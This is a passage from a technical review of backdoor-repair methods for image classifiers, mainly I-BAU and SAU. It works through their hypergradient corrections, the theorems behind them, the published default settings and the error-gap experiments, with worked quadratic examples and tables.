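The two-feature example from the last section does not meet the condition. Its loss depends on the perturbation only through the single number $u$, so the Hessian has rank one and no inverse. At the worst perturbation, $(0.10,0.995)$, it is also very close to zero. Larger networks may be similar. In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that the Hessian with respect to the input is close to zero in ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. In that case the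 fixed-point solver keeps moving in the direction of $\nabla_\delta H$, and $s$ grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Ten iterations then give a correction twice as large as five, so the number of iterations changes the repair itself, not just its numerical precision.

### A worked quadratic

A loss with one weight and one perturbation value shows when the correction is right. Take

$$H(\delta,\theta)=\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$$

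at $\theta=2$. The direct gradient is $\nabla_\theta H=\delta$. The slope in $\delta$ is $\nabla_\delta H=\theta-\delta$, the Hessian is $-1$, and the mixed derivative is 1. With no norm bound, the maximiser is $\delta=\theta$ and the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$, whose gradient at $\theta=2$ is 2.

Suppose the search starts from zero and takes one step of size 0.5, stopping at $\delta=1$, halfway to the maximiser. The direct gradient there is 1 and the correction is $s=-(-1)^{-1}(2-1)=1$, so the hypergradient is 2, which is the true value. With $\alpha=0.5$, the fixed-point solver reaches $s=0.5$, $0.75$, $0.875$, $0.9375$ and $0.969$ in its first five iterations, which gives a hypergradient of 1.97 after the fifth.

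| Situation at $\theta=2$ | $\delta$ | Direct gradient | With the correction | Gradient of the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search steps | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Search stopped early | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact maximiser | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bound $\lvert\delta\rvert\le1$ active | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With no search steps, the direct gradient is zero and the weights would not change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same problem in adversarial training, where the gradient at a poor inner solution can be zero and stop the descent. At the exact maximiser the indirect term is zero, so the gradient is correct with or without it.

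The last row has the bound $|\delta|\le1$. The best allowed perturbation is $\delta=1$, and it stays there when $\theta$ changes a little, so the response is zero. The worst-case loss is $\theta-\tfrac12$, and its gradient is 1. But the formula still gives 2, because its inputs are the same as for the early stop and it treats the nonzero slope at $\delta=1$ as if the search had stopped early.

In this example the mistake only doubles the size of the step, but it can also reverse the step's direction. If we subtract $1.5\,\theta$ from the loss, all the gradients in the table fall by 1.5. For the early stop, the direct gradient is then $-0.5$ and the true gradient is $0.5$, so the correction fixes the direction of the step. With the bound active, the true gradient is $-0.5$ and the corrected one is $0.5$, so the correction causes a step in the wrong direction. Descending along the corrected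 gradient with a learning rate of 0.2 moves $\theta$ from 2 to 1.9 and raises the worst-case loss from $-1.5$ to $-1.45$.

The "true" gradient can also mean the gradient of the loss at the point the search reaches. If the inner loop always takes a single step of size 0.5, it ends at $\delta=\theta/2$, where the loss is $\tfrac38\theta^2$, with a gradient of 1.5. Differentiating through the search step gives this number. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* uses this meaning. Because finding the exact maximum of a non-concave function is NP-hard in general, the paper models the inner player as the algorithms that player can actually run. For backdoor repair, the worst-case gradient of 2 is the more relevant target, because the attacker chose the trigger without regard to the defender's search steps. Zeng and colleagues define $\psi$ at the point the search reaches, but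 their formula approximates the gradient at the maximum.

### What to do when the norm bound binds

The problem in the last row of the table can arise whenever the search pushes $\delta$ to the edge of the perturbation set. In the two-feature example, the worst perturbation lies on that edge, and the direct gradient is already correct. Its entries are $0.50$ for the backdoor coefficient and $-0.45$ for the coefficient of $x_1$. Five solver iterations with $\alpha=0.1$ add $s\approx(0.25,2.5)$, which changes these entries to about $1.75$ and $-0.33$. These are the gradients for a perturbation of length 3.5, far outside the set.

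The mistake happens to help here. With a weight step of size 1, the corrected gradient lowers the worst-case loss from 4.53 to 3.52, while the direct gradient lowers it only to 4.08. The correction acts like a larger norm bound, so it weakens a backdoor faster but has the same drawbacks.

Zhang and colleagues derived a version of the formula for ordinary adversarial training that respects the limits. They note that the stationarity condition no longer applies when a stationary point lies outside the limits, so they replace it with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. Their limits apply to each pixel separately, and their final formula sets a pixel's response to zero when the pixel is at its limit. For the quadratic with $|\delta|\le1$, this removes the correction and leaves the correct gradient of 1.

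I-BAU limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a rule for single pixels does not apply, but a similar fix seems possible. When the worst perturbation is on the surface of the ball, $\nabla_\delta H$ points straight outwards, since otherwise moving $\delta$ along the surface could raise the loss. A small change in the weights can only move $\delta$ along the surface, at right angles to $\nabla_\delta H$, so the indirect term is zero. A defender could therefore remove the outward part of $\nabla_\delta H$ before running the solver. The published results do not cover this change to Algorithm 1.

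A simpler precaution is to print the $\ell_2$ norm of $\delta$ after each search. If it is below $C$, the correction at least targets the right point. If it repeatedly equals $C$, the defender can raise the bound or use the direct gradient alone. This is another reason to use the large bound that Zeng and colleagues recommend. Even without the $\ell_2$ limit, which they removed against WaNet, the inner problem is still constrained because the perturbation has to stay within the 0-to-1 pixel range.

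### The argument against Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training ignores the indirect term, usually on the basis of Danskin's theorem. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the maximum of $H(\delta,\theta)$ over a closed and bounded set of perturbations. If $H$ is continuously differentiable in $\theta$ and has a single maximiser $\delta^*$, then $\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H(\delta^*,\theta)$. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their case for adversarial training on this result in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

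Zeng and colleagues are right that an inexact search breaks the theorem's condition, and the quadratic shows the effect. Their objection about convexity goes too far, because the version that Madry and colleagues use needs only a continuously differentiable loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version that requires convexity in the outer variable, but that version describes the complete set of subgradients, which are generalised slopes at points where the maximum has a kink. For example, $H=\delta\sin\theta-\tfrac12\delta^2$ is not convex in $\theta$, yet the direct gradient at its maximiser $\delta^*=\sin\theta$ and the gradient of its worst-case loss $\tfrac12\sin^2\theta$ both equal $\sin\theta\cos\theta$.

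A more serious problem arises when several perturbations maximise the loss. Madry and colleagues concluded that the gradient at any one of them, if it is not zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in this direction raises that loss, however small the learning rate.

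This can happen with only two weights. Let the loss be $H=\theta_1+3\delta\theta_2$ with $|\delta|\le1$, and start at $\theta_2=0$, where every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the search returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is $(1,3)$. A weight step of size $\beta$ lowers $\theta_1$ by $\beta$ and takes $\theta_2$ to $-3\beta$. The perturbation $\delta=-1$ now adds $9\beta$ to the loss, so the worst-case loss rises by $8\beta$.

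I-BAU's correction does not fix this. The slope in $\delta$ is $3\theta_2=0$, so the indirect term vanishes and the hypergradient is still $(1,3)$. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a remedy by Latorre and colleagues, which collects a finite set of adversarial examples and finds the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the two-weight loss, averaging the gradients at $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ gives $(1,0)$, and a step against this gradient lowers the loss for every perturbation.

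A model with several backdoors could plausibly have the same problem. If two triggers are about equally damaging, the inner loop returns one shared perturbation, and the update against it may strengthen the other trigger. Zeng and colleagues needed more than 200 rounds to repair their CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers, while one round was enough for most single-target attacks. The number of backdoors alone may explain much of that difference.

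Ordinary adversarial training works despite flaws in its theory. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but reports good robustness in practice. On CIFAR-10, the method of Latorre and colleagues gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable than ordinary adversarial training. But they found that ordinary adversarial training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common design, and that current theory could not explain why. The direct gradient's lack of theoretical justification is therefore a weak reason to expect it to fail.

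The closest experimental support for keeping the indirect term comes from Zhang and colleagues, though in adversarial training instead of backdoor repair. They compared their method with Fast-AT, which takes a single search step using the sign of the gradient and ignores the indirect term. Ignoring it is consistent with that step, because the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere. They trained CIFAR-10 models with pixel limits of 8/255 and 16/255, and attacked each model with the limit it was trained on:

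| Method | Limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 8/255 | 82.39% | 45.49% | 23.1 |
| With the indirect term | 8/255 | 79.97% | 48.83% | 61.4 |
| Fast-AT | 16/255 | 44.15% | 21.83% | 23.1 |
| With the indirect term | 16/255 | 68.16% | 27.69% | 61.4 |

The gain does not come from the indirect term alone, since the new method also drops the sign from the search step. Zhang and colleagues also gave the term very little weight. Under the chain rule, the direct gradient and the indirect term should have the same learning rate, but at the 8/255 limit, their settings make the indirect term's rate about 0.5% of the direct gradient's. They use a separate rate to control errors in the product of second-order and first-order derivatives, both of which come from the same small batch of images.

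A controlled test of I-BAU's correction would run Algorithm 1 with it and again with $s=0$, keeping the search, clean set and number of rounds the same. A defender can do this with little compute on a model with a known backdoor before relying on the correction.

### Default settings

Published settings for I-BAU differ considerably. The README for Zeng and colleagues' released code gives an example command for a CIFAR-10 model. *BackdoorBench* also implements I-BAU, and its documentation page *defense.i_bau* lists the defaults. A dash means that the command or page does not set the value.

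| Setting | Paper | README example | BackdoorBench default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD or Adam | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 | – |
| Rounds | 1 for most single-target attacks | 3 | 10 |
| Solver iterations | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| $\ell_2$ norm bound | 10 | – | – |
| Clean set | 5,000 test images | Part of the test set | Set by a ratio |

The meaning of $K$ varies, which is likely to cause mistakes. In Algorithm 1, $K$ is the number of rounds. In BackdoorBench's settings, `K` is the maximum number of solver iterations, and `n_rounds` is the number of rounds. The README's `--K 5` probably also refers to solver iterations, since the paper uses five of them.

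The learning rate varies most. Zeng and colleagues used 0.1 for both loops in their main experiments but 0.0001 against WaNet. Adam's first update moves every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so a rate of 0.1 can be drastic for a network with small weights. The correction therefore matters on that update only for weights whose gradient changes sign because of it. Starting at 0.001 or below and raising the rate only if the weights barely move is safer than copying the paper's 0.1.

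The right number of rounds depends on the attack, which the defender does not know. Besides the single-round cases, Zeng and colleagues used three rounds against an attack that replaced the whole picture with a Hello Kitty image. Against a hidden-trigger attack, 20 rounds lowered ASR from 89.00% to 11.10%, and 90 rounds lowered it to 0.23%. They ran 100 rounds for their main GTSRB results. On CIFAR-10, they reported I-BAU's results at the point where its clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective rival defence. In practice, a defender has no such reference point and cannot measure ASR without the trigger. The practical choice is to set the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy in advance and run I-BAU until it reaches that loss or a maximum number of rounds.

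That accuracy has to be measured on images the repair did not use. The README's default takes the clean set from the test set, so scoring the repaired model on the full test set would include some images used in the repair.

The scale of the pixel values also matters, because the released implementation expects values from 0 to 1. The original code for the Input-Aware attack loaded images with values from about $-1.99$ to $2.13$, so Zeng and colleagues had to change it. A bound of 10 on that scale equals only about 2.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the search would miss many triggers that the intended bound covers.

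Even with the same settings, the number of rounds may not match the paper. Zeng and colleagues ran their experiments on NVIDIA TITAN Xp cards and found that they needed more rounds on GTX TITAN X and GTX 2080 Ti cards. They recommend the TITAN Xp for reproducing their exact numbers.

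## What the I-BAU theorems prove and what they assume

Zeng and colleagues support I-BAU with three theorems. Theorem 1 bounds how far the implicit hypergradient can be from the gradient it approximates. Theorems 2 and 3 bound how often a linear classifier and a neural network, respectively, will misclassify new images that carry a shared perturbation. Their paper does not evaluate these bounds numerically, and the numerical evaluations and proof checks below are not theirs.

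### Theorem 1: the error in one gradient

Theorem 1 is about a single weight update. It assumes that, for the current weights $\theta$, the inner problem has one solution. After $t$ search steps and $k$ solver iterations, the error of the hypergradient satisfies

$$\big\|\tilde\nabla\psi(\theta)-\nabla\psi(\theta)\big\|\le\Big(c_1+c_2\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-q}\Big)\rho(t)+c_3\,q^k.$$

After $t$ search steps, at most a fraction $\rho(t)$ of the initial distance to the solution remains. The number $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on how steep and curved the loss is. More search steps shrink $\rho(t)$, and more solver iterations shrink $q^k$.

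Grazzi and colleagues proved the bound for a general class of nested problems, and Zeng and colleagues work out its constants for I-BAU. They also use $t$ for both the number of search steps and the number of solver iterations, which hides a limitation of the bound. If the solver always runs for five iterations, the last term stays at $c_3q^5$ however long the search runs.

The size of $q$ depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature in the perturbation to its smallest. With the best step size, $q=(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. The table covers five solver iterations, the number used in the I-BAU paper, and ten, the BackdoorBench default.

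| Condition number | $q$ | $q^5$ | $q^{10}$ | Iterations until $q^k$ is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 231 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2,303 |

With the best step size, $c_3$ becomes $GM/\mu$, where $G$ bounds the slope of the loss in the perturbation, $M$ bounds the mixed second derivatives and $\mu$ is the weakest curvature. The indirect term can be no larger than this, so $q^k$ is the share of that term that may still be missing after $k$ iterations. At a condition number of 100, five iterations may leave out 90% of it.

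Zeng and colleagues do not measure the condition number of their networks. It is very large if the loss is almost flat in even one direction, and a picture with 3,072 values has many directions in which that could happen. Grazzi and colleagues tested the solvers on four small problems that satisfy the theorem's conditions, and even there both the fixed-point and conjugate gradient methods were far from convergence after ten iterations.

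### Why the bound does not favour the hypergradient

Grazzi and colleagues' theorem allows the two loops to optimise different functions. In hyperparameter tuning, for example, the inner loop fits a model to training data and the outer loop scores it on validation data. When the functions differ, the indirect term usually stays large even if the inner solution is exact. In I-BAU both loops use the same loss $H$, so the indirect term vanishes at an exact inner solution.

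This gives a much simpler bound for the direct gradient alone. Suppose the direct gradient changes by at most $\eta_2$ per unit change in the perturbation. The search ends within $\rho(t)\,C$ of the solution, where $C$ is the norm bound, so the error in the direct gradient is at most $\eta_2C\rho(t)$. The constant $c_1$ in Theorem 1 contains $\eta_2C$ plus another positive term. The theorem's error bound for the corrected gradient is therefore higher than this bound for the direct gradient, so the theorem doesn't justify computing the correction.

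Upper limits can be loose, however, and a first-order expansion shows that the correction helps. If the search stops a small distance $e$ from the solution, the direct gradient's error is at most about $Me$. The solver reduces that limit to about $q^kMe$, plus a remainder proportional to $e^2$. Five iterations cut the limit to 37% of its original size with a condition number of 10, but only to 90% with a condition number of 100. The expansion also shows that the error vanishes as the search gets longer, even with a fixed number of solver iterations. Theorem 1 does not establish this.

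Theorem 1, which Zeng and colleagues call a convergence bound, shows that the estimate of the gradient converges while the weights stay fixed. It does not show that repeated updates bring the weights to any particular point. Even if the weights settled where the hypergradient is zero, the worst-case loss there could still be high, so a trigger could still work. Grazzi and colleagues add that a more precise hypergradient may make descent more likely to get trapped in a bad local minimum.

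### A maximisation that assumes a convex loss

A function is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and strongly concave if it curves downwards in the same way. A search for the highest loss can end at a unique point inside the perturbation set if the loss is strongly concave, but Zeng and colleagues assume that $H$ is strongly convex in $\delta$.

The signs in the proof are also inconsistent. The search step, $\delta+\alpha\nabla_\delta H$, is gradient ascent, but the appendix gives its derivative as $I-\alpha\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the derivative of a gradient descent step. For example, if $H=\tfrac12\delta^2$ and $\alpha=1$, the ascent step doubles $\delta$ every time and never converges, while the descent step goes straight to $\delta=0$, the least damaging perturbation.

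The proof is easy to repair by assuming a strongly concave loss and changing the sign in the derivative, but the losses defenders use are not strongly concave.

Even a linear classifier fails the test. Let $z_j$ be its score for class $j$. The cross-entropy loss for a picture of class $y$ is

$$L=\log\sum_j e^{\,z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)}.$$

The scores are linear in $\delta$, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex. An average of convex functions is also convex, so $H$ is convex. Its maximum over the perturbation set is therefore on the boundary, as in the two-feature example, and the formula for the response Jacobian does not apply there.

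Networks with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, have the same difficulty within each region of $\delta$ where no unit switches on or off. The scores there are linear in $\delta$ and the loss is convex, so it has no local maximum inside the region unless it is flat there. Any other local maximum must lie on the edge of the perturbation set or on a boundary where a unit switches, and the second derivatives may not exist at such a boundary. The main network in the I-BAU experiments uses a smoother unit, ELU, so its loss can curve downwards in places, but nothing guarantees that it does so in every direction.

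Grazzi and colleagues trained equilibrium models, which compute their output by repeating one transformation until it settles, on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. When they forced the transformation to shrink distances, as Theorem 1 requires, training was stable with every method. Without that constraint, both implicit solvers were unstable at all but a few learning rates, while differentiating through the steps was less affected. The experiment did not involve backdoors, but I-BAU uses the same solvers without that constraint.

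### Newer theory for inner problems without this shape

Since 2023, several papers have looked for weaker conditions. They usually write the inner problem as a minimisation, so a "convex" inner problem in their results corresponds to a concave one in I-BAU.

*On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) shows that finding a point with a small hypergradient is computationally hard in general when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex, and so may have flat directions. The problem becomes tractable under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that the slope of the inner loss vanish only at a global optimum. This condition allows a non-convex loss with several equally good solutions, but it excludes inferior local peaks, where the inner loop of a backdoor repair can get stuck.

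*Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) reports that when the inner problem is merely convex, the outer objective can be discontinuous and may have no stationary point. It studies uniform convexity, a condition between convexity and strong convexity that covers functions such as $y^4$, whose curvature is zero at the minimum.

These warnings apply only partly to I-BAU, because its two loops share a loss. The exact maximum of a continuous loss over a closed and bounded set changes continuously with the weights, even if the perturbation that attains it jumps. In practice, however, the search may end at any of several peaks, as in the two-feature example. A small weight update can send it to a different peak and abruptly change the loss that the outer loop minimizes.

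*A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) sorts existing methods by whether they guarantee a global inner optimum, and finds that many recent ones guarantee only a stationary point. It also describes a result relevant to I-BAU. If the Hessian is invertible at every stationary point of the inner problem, the local optima form a finite number of separate curves as the outer variable changes. An accurate hypergradient then describes how the loss changes along one of these curves, but doesn't reflect triggers near other peaks.

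The strongest recent guarantee for non-convex inner problems is in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026). It requires the inner solution to satisfy a curvature condition as well as have zero slope. The algorithm converges with high probability, but the guarantee requires one of its step counts to grow roughly as $(t+1)^{8p}$, where $t$ is the outer round and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1/3. Algorithm 1 of I-BAU keeps its step counts fixed and does not check curvature.

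Other methods avoid the hypergradient formula. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (2024) lists some that replace the inner problem with a penalty or a smoothed version of it. The 2025 paper also describes one for non-convex inner problems with constraints, the case closest to I-BAU's norm bound. That method turns the constraint into a term that rises steeply near the boundary, and its guarantee holds only as the number of steps goes to infinity. A defender would have to change I-BAU's algorithm to use any of these results.

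### Theorem 2: new pictures and linear classifiers

Theorems 2 and 3 concern generalization. The outer loop makes the model resist perturbations on the clean set, but the trigger will appear on other pictures. In ordinary adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed pictures can be much lower outside the training set. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a CIFAR-10 network that classified about 96% of perturbed training pictures correctly but only 47% of perturbed test pictures.

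For a linear classifier whose weights have norm at most $C_\theta$, Theorem 2 says that, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the choice of $n$ clean pictures,

$$\Pr[\text{error on }x+\delta]\le\hat R_\gamma(\theta)+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}.$$

The first term is the share of clean pictures that, with $\delta$ added, the classifier gets wrong or gets right by a margin of at most $\gamma$. This term depends on the attacker's actual trigger, which the defender cannot test. A low loss in the inner loop limits the term only if the search found the worst perturbation in the whole set. The number $\chi$ is the largest norm of any picture.

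The middle term comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. The proof assigns each clean picture a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and measures how closely the best classifier's scores can follow those signs. Since $\delta$ is the same for every picture, its contribution is one fixed vector times the sum of $n$ random signs. That sum is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size, so dividing by $n$ leaves a contribution of $C/\sqrt n$.

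Zeng and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues' corresponding bound for adversarial examples has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. They conclude that robustness to backdoors should generalise better than robustness to adversarial examples when the inputs are large. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is 55.4, so the difference looks important.

It comes from the choice of norm, however, and not from sharing the perturbation. Yin and colleagues limit the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, while Theorem 2 limits its $\ell_2$ norm. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, worked out the factor for linear classifiers with two classes and any pair of norms. If the perturbation has an $\ell_r$ limit and the weights have an $\ell_p$ limit, the factor is

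$$\max\big(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},\,1\big).$$

It is 1 with $\ell_2$ limits on both the perturbation and the weights, even though every image has its own perturbation. It is $\sqrt d$ if the limit on the perturbation is $\ell_\infty$ instead.

For two classes, the reason is that the worst $\ell_2$ change of length $C$ lowers a linear classifier's margin by the same amount on every picture, $C$ times the norm of its weights. Separate perturbations therefore add one fixed number times a sum of random signs, just as a shared one does. The factor $\sqrt d$ converts between two ways of measuring size. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.2 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 11.1, close to the bound of 10 that Zeng and colleagues use, so the two theorems give similar penalties for perturbations of similar size.

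Sharing one perturbation across images may still help in neural networks, where separate perturbations can exploit a different weakness in each image. Theorem 2 does not cover that case.

### Putting numbers into Theorem 2

The largest possible norm of a CIFAR-10 picture, with values from 0 to 1, is $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. Take a weight norm of 1, a norm bound of 10 and the 5,000 clean pictures that Zeng and colleagues used. The middle term is then

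$$\frac{2\times1\times(55.4+10)}{\sqrt{5000}}\approx1.85.$$

An error rate can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound in this case. If every image were a uniform mid-grey, with a norm of 27.7, the term would still be about 1.07. When $\chi=55.4$, the term falls below 1 at about 17,000 clean images and reaches 0.1 only at about 1.7 million, far more than CIFAR-10 contains. The bound also still depends on the dimension through the image norm, since $\chi$ can be as large as $\sqrt d$.

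The true penalty for a multi-class linear classifier should be higher, because the printed term leaves out the margin $\gamma$. Multiplying all the weights and $\gamma$ by 0.001 changes neither the predictions nor $\hat R_\gamma$, but it reduces the printed term from 1.85 to less than 0.002. A bound that rescaling can tighten in this way cannot be correct. Yin and colleagues' comparable bounds divide by $\gamma$, which cancels the rescaling, and also grow with the number of classes. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and the same picture and weight norms, their bound for unperturbed pictures already has a middle term of about 31.

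### Theorem 3: the perturbation as extra weights

Theorem 3 extends the argument to a neural network with $L$ layers. Its main term is

$$\frac{48\ln(n)\,(\|X\|+\sqrt n)\,\sqrt{\ln(2W(W+n))}}{\gamma n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\varrho_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The rows of $X$ are the clean images, and $W$ is the largest dimension of any layer, including the input. For layer $i$, $s_i$ bounds how much the weights can stretch a vector, $\varrho_i$ bounds the slope of the nonlinearity, and $a_i$ bounds the sum of the lengths of the columns of the weight matrix.

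The proof adapts an earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for ordinary training. Their method counts how many representative networks it takes for every network in the class to lie close to one of them. To reuse it, Zeng and colleagues move the shared perturbation from the pictures into the weights. If $A_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $n$ ones, then

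$$(X+\mathbf 1\delta^\top)A_1=\begin{bmatrix}X & I_n\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\ \mathbf 1\delta^\top A_1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The pictures on the right are clean, apart from $n$ extra columns that label each picture. The perturbation now appears as $n$ extra rows of weights, and the existing counting argument still works with a larger weight matrix.

Those extra rows cause a problem. They are $n$ copies of the same row, so their combined length grows as $\sqrt n$. The proof accordingly replaces the first layer's limit $a_0$ with

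$$a_1=a_0\big(1+m_1\sqrt n\,C\big),$$

where $m_1$ is the number of outputs of the first layer. The fraction at the front of the main term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, because $\|X\|$ itself grows as $\sqrt n$. When the first layer dominates the sum, the two effects cancel and only the logarithms remain, and they grow with $n$. Going from 500 to 5,000 clean pictures then makes the main term about 40% larger. Zeng and colleagues state the opposite, that the theorem shows better generalisation as $n$ grows.

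The term is also far too large to be informative. For 5,000 mid-grey CIFAR-10 images, with $\gamma$ and every $s_i$ and $\varrho_i$ equal to 1, the front fraction alone is about 700. Yin and colleagues note that traditional bounds for deep networks are often vacuous, although newer ones that account for the margin tend to follow the pattern of experimental results. A bound that is too large can still be useful if it follows that pattern, but this one increases as the clean set grows, when it should decrease.

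The fault lies in the proof and looks repairable. All the copies are identical, so one extra column of ones can replace the $n$ extra columns:

$$(X+\mathbf 1\delta^\top)A_1=\begin{bmatrix}X & \mathbf 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\ \delta^\top A_1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The weight matrix now gains a single row, and the first layer's limit becomes $a_0(1+C)$, with no $\sqrt n$. The factor $m_1$ also disappears, because it came from counting the columns twice in the proof. With this change, the main term would fall roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms, but it would still be much too large to guarantee a low error rate.

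### The measured error gaps

Zeng and colleagues also tested Theorem 3 empirically. They poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set with the Trojan watermark, trained a ResNet-18 on it for 50 epochs and repaired the model with I-BAU. They then measured the error gap, the absolute difference between the training error and the test error with the original trigger. The gaps are averages over five runs.

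| Clean images | Measured gap (percentage points) | Gap expected from sampling noise alone | Main term of Theorem 3, relative to 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.67 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 2,500 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 1.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.40 |

The measured gap falls by a factor of nearly five, while the theorem's main term rises. The experiment agrees only with the expectation that more clean data helps, although Zeng and colleagues present it as agreeing with the theorem.

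Even that support is weak. The third column shows the average gap that noise alone would produce if the repaired model's true error rate were 10% on both sets, with training error measured on the clean images and test error on 5,000 images. Noise makes the absolute difference between the two measured error rates positive on average even when the true rates are equal. This effect shrinks as the clean set grows because the training error becomes less noisy. The measured gaps are close enough to these values that they may contain little besides noise. They still suggest that the repair generalises well from as few as 500 images, since a large failure on new pictures would have produced a much larger gap.

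The second experiment compared three architectures, each with 5,000 clean images. The gap was 0.35 points for ResNet-18, 0.27 for GoogLeNet and 0.24 for DenseNet-121, whose widths $W$ Zeng and colleagues list as 512, 832 and 1,024. They read this as a positive correlation between width and generalisation that matches Theorem 3. But the theorem's limit rises by about 2.5% as $W$ goes from 512 to 1,024, so it gives no reason to expect wider networks to do better. The networks also differ in depth, structure and number of weights, which ranges from 6.6 million to 11.7 million. In addition, the theorem counts the input as a layer, so its $W$ is at least 3,072 for all three.

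## Running SAU on examples that fool both models

I-BAU's inner loop looks for one change that makes the model fail on every clean picture. Wei and colleagues object that this assumes the same trigger works on any picture. Warping and sample-specific triggers break that assumption, so I-BAU offers no guarantee against them.

Ordinary adversarial training can handle a trigger that varies, but it trains the model to resist every damaging change in the perturbation set, and most of those changes may be unrelated to the backdoor. SAU trains only against changes that fool the poisoned model and the model being repaired in the same way.

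### How loosely adversarial risk limits the attack

Backdoor risk is the ASR on the clean set. Adversarial risk is the fraction of the same images, those outside the target class, that the model misclassifies under some perturbation in the set $S$.

Like the argument for a large norm bound, SAU's theory assumes that the trigger's change to any picture lies in $S$. Under this assumption, adversarial risk is an upper bound on backdoor risk. The change can differ from picture to picture, so the theory also covers warping, as long as the difference between the warped picture and the original lies in $S$. For WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, that difference fell outside $S$.

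The limit is loose, though. Wei and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training for 100 passes over the clean set on a Tiny ImageNet model with a Blended backdoor, and found a gap of 96.41 percentage points between adversarial risk and backdoor risk. The backdoor risk fluctuated during training, and clean accuracy dropped sharply. Lowering adversarial risk as a stand-in for backdoor risk can therefore badly damage the model while doing little against the trigger.

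### One picture and two models

SAU keeps the poisoned model frozen and repairs a copy of it by updating the copy's weights.

Take a clean picture of a cat, and suppose the attacker's target class is plane. The defender adds a small change to the picture and runs it through both models:

| Poisoned model's answer | Answer of the model under repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Plane | Shared adversarial example |
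| Cat | Dog | Fools only the model under repair |
| Plane | Dog | Fools both models, into different classes |
| Plane | Cat | The model under repair resists the change |

A shared adversarial example is a perturbed input that both models assign to the same wrong class. If the backdoor's target is plane, a picture that both models misclassify as dog still counts, because the defender does not know the target.

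Suppose the change is the attacker's real trigger, and adding it to this picture makes the poisoned model answer plane. The attack succeeds on the model under repair only if that model also answers plane, which makes the triggered picture a shared adversarial example. If the model under repair answers dog, it is wrong, but the attack has failed. A change that leaves the poisoned model answering cat does not activate its backdoor, so it cannot be the trigger.

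The argument does not cover pictures on which the trigger never worked. If the poisoned model still labels a cat picture "cat" when the trigger is present, the repair could make the model label it "plane", and the two models would not share that error. The theory handles these pictures separately.

Wei and colleagues compared the internal features that a network with a BadNets backdoor computes for different pictures, and the results support the focus on shared examples. The features of a shared adversarial example were at a distance of 38.75 from those of the triggered picture, compared with 80.55 for an adversarial example that was not shared. The trigger, a white patch, was outside the perturbation set in this test, so a shared example's features can resemble those of the triggered picture even when the search cannot reproduce the trigger.

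### The chain of bounds

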